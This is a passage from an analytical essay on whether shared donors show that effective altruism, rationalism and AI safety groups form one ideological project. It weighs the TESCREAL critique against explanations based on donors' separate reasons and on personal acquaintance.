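Brennan mainly complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as if they accepted all of them. In an FAQ, Torres denied ever claiming this and said that effective altruists who work only on global poverty or animal welfare are not "TESCREALists". The clarification is reasonable, but it weakens the argument from money. If those people are outside the project, so are gifts to GiveWell's charities, which account for most of the money that links effective altruism to AI safety.

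Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing from the left, call the acronym a conspiracy theory that joins incompatible philosophies and ignores the progressive wing of each. One reader replied that no conspiracy is needed to notice that Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit most of the labels. Hughes has a personal interest because he gave the 2002 advice that Gleiberman regards as the start of the rebranding. He may have wanted a more attractive public image, or believed that governments should make new technology safe and available to everyone. Sincere reformers also think about how to persuade others, so the advice is weak evidence of a disguise.

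Oliver Habryka made a similar objection: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them." He runs Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, so he would probably know if cosmists were important allies of the rationalists today. His remark is weaker evidence against a claim that rationalism has cosmist roots, because the cosmist Ben Goertzel was research director at Yudkowsky's institute in 2007, long before Habryka ran Lightcone.

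Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI, has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores many strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the more important one about history. UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview with a researcher who studies the politics of AI, describes one of the missing strands. In the 1980s, people in the American military and at Stanford portrayed Japan's AI programme as a bid for world domination, which helped to raise money for military research in the United States. Rivalry between states, commercial profit and scientific curiosity can all explain why people try to build powerful AI. To the extent that they do, the donors' ideology is less needed as an explanation.

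### Money that follows acquaintance

In 2023 Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson criticized the AI safety movement as a "near-monoculture". Their criticism suggests a third account of the funding, in which donors support people mainly because they know them or friends recommend them, rather than because of a common ideology or a separate analysis of each cause.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: community building through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions.

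Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and chooses a career to reduce the risks of AI. The student gets a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. No donor has to tell this person what to think. In any later grant application, the former student will probably use terms the assessors like and mention people they trust.

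Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* why trust matters so much in this field. Funders trying to prevent human extinction can't directly measure their success, as a funder of environmental work can by testing a river's water quality before and after a project. When AI safety was new, it also had no degree courses or established careers to help judge applicants, and much of its research appeared on forums without formal peer review. Grantmakers had to rely on indirect signs of quality and on advisers, whom they often knew.

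Two other works describe drawbacks of this arrangement. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' findings about the community's reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders can check their work without knowing them.

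The movements' conferences also brought donors and recipients together. Interviewing Tallinn at an effective altruism conference, Nathan Labenz recalled that they had met eight years earlier, when Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit (*Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018)). Tallinn's first gift to Leverage Research also came about through a meeting at a Summit. Leverage studied psychology, so a shared theory of AI doesn't easily explain his support.

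Campos and Schiff compare friendships between AI developers and AI safety advocates to friendships between oil executives and environmental activists. They warn that such ties may make funders reluctant to support anything the companies would see as hostile. But they also describe a network full of disagreement. Its members share the habit of asking what would have happened without a grant. If ten other teams are already pursuing Alice's idea, for example, paying Alice to pursue it adds little. Members still disagree about whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did more good than harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

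This account also has a weakness, since acquaintance may itself be a result of shared belief. People went to the Singularity Summit because they already cared about superhuman AI. Grant records rarely show whether friends who support the same charity influenced each other or became friends because they already had similar interests.

### Five predictions

Evidence helps to decide between these views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose you think the single-project view has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that the observed overlap among donors would be 90 percent likely if it is right and 80 percent likely if it is wrong. Learning about the overlap should then raise your confidence only to 53 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.85). A fact that is 20 percent likely if the view is right and 60 percent likely if it is wrong would lower your confidence from 50 to 25 percent (0.10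 ÷ 0.40). The table therefore concentrates on points where the views differ.

| What to check | Single project | Separate reasons | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving outside the bundle | Little, or mainly for the donor's image | Plenty, for reasons unrelated to AGI | Depends on whom the donor knows |
| Giving across the whole bundle | Substantial money for every part | Money for the parts that interest the donor | Money for the parts where the donor has friends or advisers |
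| What donors do when a recipient changes its mind | Stay, unless it abandons the shared vision | Leave, if their own reason no longer applies | Stay as long as they trust its people |
| Whether donors agree on recipients | Yes, on most of them | Mainly where there are few groups to choose from | Yes, on groups whose leaders they know |
| Whether recipients' views follow the money | Little change, because they agreed from the start | Little change, because they keep their own views | They grow closer to the donors' views through contact |

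The funders' giving outside the bundle is strong evidence against a single project. Moskovitz and Tuna's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations is far larger than their known gifts to AI safety, and Torres has clarified that global poverty is outside the project. Gleiberman could reply that the malaria grants make the rest look respectable. But Moskovitz and Tuna promised most of this money in 2026, when AI safety was already well known and needed less help to look respectable. Buterin's gift for India's Covid-19 emergency and Thiel's support for the study of René Girard also had obvious reasons unrelated to any such project.

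The evidence on giving across the bundle is mixed. Some donors have supported all five movements, and we would expect fewer such donors if each donor had chosen causes in isolation. But transhumanism received very little, and cosmist and extropian groups apparently received nothing. Moskovitz's transhumanist gifts were made through SFF on its assessors' advice, which fits the acquaintance account best.

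Donors have reacted differently to changes in the organizations they fund. Thiel gradually stopped funding MIRI as it lost its enthusiasm for faster progress, and Buterin criticized FLI when it turned to political campaigning. Both had given for their own reasons, which no longer applied. Tallinn kept funding MIRI through two changes of aim. Moskovitz stopped funding Lightcone mainly because he objected to people the rationalists welcomed, so he seems to have lost trust in the community's judgment.

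All three views can explain why nearly every donor gave to MIRI, since for years few similar groups existed. Donors' later choices are more informative. Tallinn and Moskovitz funded many of the same groups in SFF's 2026 round, though often in very different amounts. When Lightcone needed help with FTX's claim, Tallinn paid and Open Philanthropy refused. The many recusals among SFF's assessors over Lightcone suggest that personal ties were common.

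Recipients' views have shifted to match their funders' in some cases but not in others. MIRI began campaigning for a halt without knowing which of its funders would support the change, and FLI abandoned much of the plan it had shown Buterin. Both had large reserves, so they could risk disagreeing with a donor. Groups that needed Good Ventures' next grant had less freedom to do so, and Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced a chilling effect.

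Supporters of the single-project view could explain more of these results by defining the project to include everyone who expects AGI to transform the future, whether they want to build it or delay it. There is some evidence for grouping them together. In 2018 Nate Soares, who now helps to lead MIRI's campaign for a halt, wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to human extinction, so he and many AGI enthusiasts may well hope for a similar future. But knowing that a donor belongs to so broad a project doesn't help us predict whether they will fund a laboratory or a campaign to close it, which is the choice that matters most to everyone else.

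### From shared money to shared belief

The argument from a common donor to a common ideology has five steps, and it gets weaker as it goes on.

1. **The donor paid both groups.** This step usually holds. Public records can establish it, apart from anonymous gifts and money that passed through intermediaries.
2. **The donor chose both groups.** This often holds, but not always. Musk left the choice of projects in 2015 to FLI's panel, and Jed McCaleb let SFF's process divide much of his money.
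3. **The donor agreed with both groups.** This is often doubtful. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI while it remained sceptical of the research, and Buterin gave FLI tokens that he wanted to get rid of quickly.
4. **The two groups agree with each other.** This does not follow from the earlier steps, even when all of them hold.
5. **The groups are working together to promote the same ideology.** This needs evidence of joint work, which a list of donors can't supply.

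The argument fails at the fourth step because a donor can agree with two groups about different things. Buterin shares the SENS Research Foundation's wish to end ageing and MIRI's fear of superintelligent machines. But a biologist at SENS could find that fear absurd, and a researcher at MIRI could have no interest in living for centuries. Buterin's donations to both groups are therefore some evidence of his own views, but almost none of what the groups think of each other.

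Some pairs of groups share beliefs, but there is better evidence for this than their shared donors. For instance, Yudkowsky founded both MIRI and LessWrong, and his writings shaped both. That is reason to expect the two groups to have much in common, regardless of who funded them.

There is also some evidence for the fifth step in particular cases, such as SFF's joint 2026 round and the help for FTX's former grantees. These involved cooperation in raising and distributing money, which a donor can join without trying to promote every recipient's ideas.

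### How a common donor can make groups more alike

Shared funding can also cause shared belief, even where it began as poor evidence of it, most simply through selection. For example, 20 groups might each spend $1 million a year, with ten wanting to build AI carefully and ten wanting to stop it. If a large donor's grants allow the first ten to grow by 50 percent a year while the others stay the same size, after four years the first ten will together spend $50.6 million a year and the others $10 million. The first ten's share of the spending will have risen from 50 to 84 percent without anyone changing their mind. They will also have most of the jobs, so newcomers will mostly learn their view.

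Something similar may have happened in AI safety after 2015. Campos and Schiff describe influence shifting from MIRI's circle towards people such as Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who expected AI to improve more gradually and to be easier to make safe. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led, had granted the field $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff think this money allowed it to "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", including training courses, conferences and new organizations. The money was probably not the only cause, since Amodei and Christiano also worked directly on leading AI systems, and many researchers may have found their approach more useful.

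The same process can operate outside the movements. In the UCLA DataX interview, Ahmed says that philanthropic money has placed journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that some of them arrive already thinking about AI in the AI safety community's terms. If so, the money spreads a view by giving a larger audience to people who already hold it. Ahmed estimates that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field. Readers could easily mistake their opinions for expert consensus. Silva sees a similar influence on AI companies, whose published safety frameworks reflect the field's concern with catastrophe.

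Self-censorship, like that which followed Good Ventures' exits, can add to the effect of selection, and so can applicants' copying of successful proposals. Each decision can be sensible for the group that makes it, but together these decisions narrow the range of work.

Donors can also work against this. SFF backs projects that excite a single assessor, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's unusual pessimism in the institute's favour. Having many donors also helps, but only if they rely on different advisers.

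The influence also runs from recipients to donors. Yudkowsky's writing persuaded Tallinn to worry about AI before Tallinn became one of his main supporters. Fortune reports instead that investing in DeepMind first alarmed Tallinn. Neither account describes a donor bringing an ideology to a group that lacked one. Money then helped Yudkowsky's ideas reach more people, as Crary says, but some of the donors were among the first people those ideas convinced.

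Researchers could measure how much a common donor changes recipients' views by comparing applicants that narrowly won a grant with similar ones that narrowly missed it, using what each group published before and after the decision. If the winners' views converged more than the losers' did, the grants were probably part of the reason. SFF may already have much of the data, because its assessors put a value on each application they consider, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.
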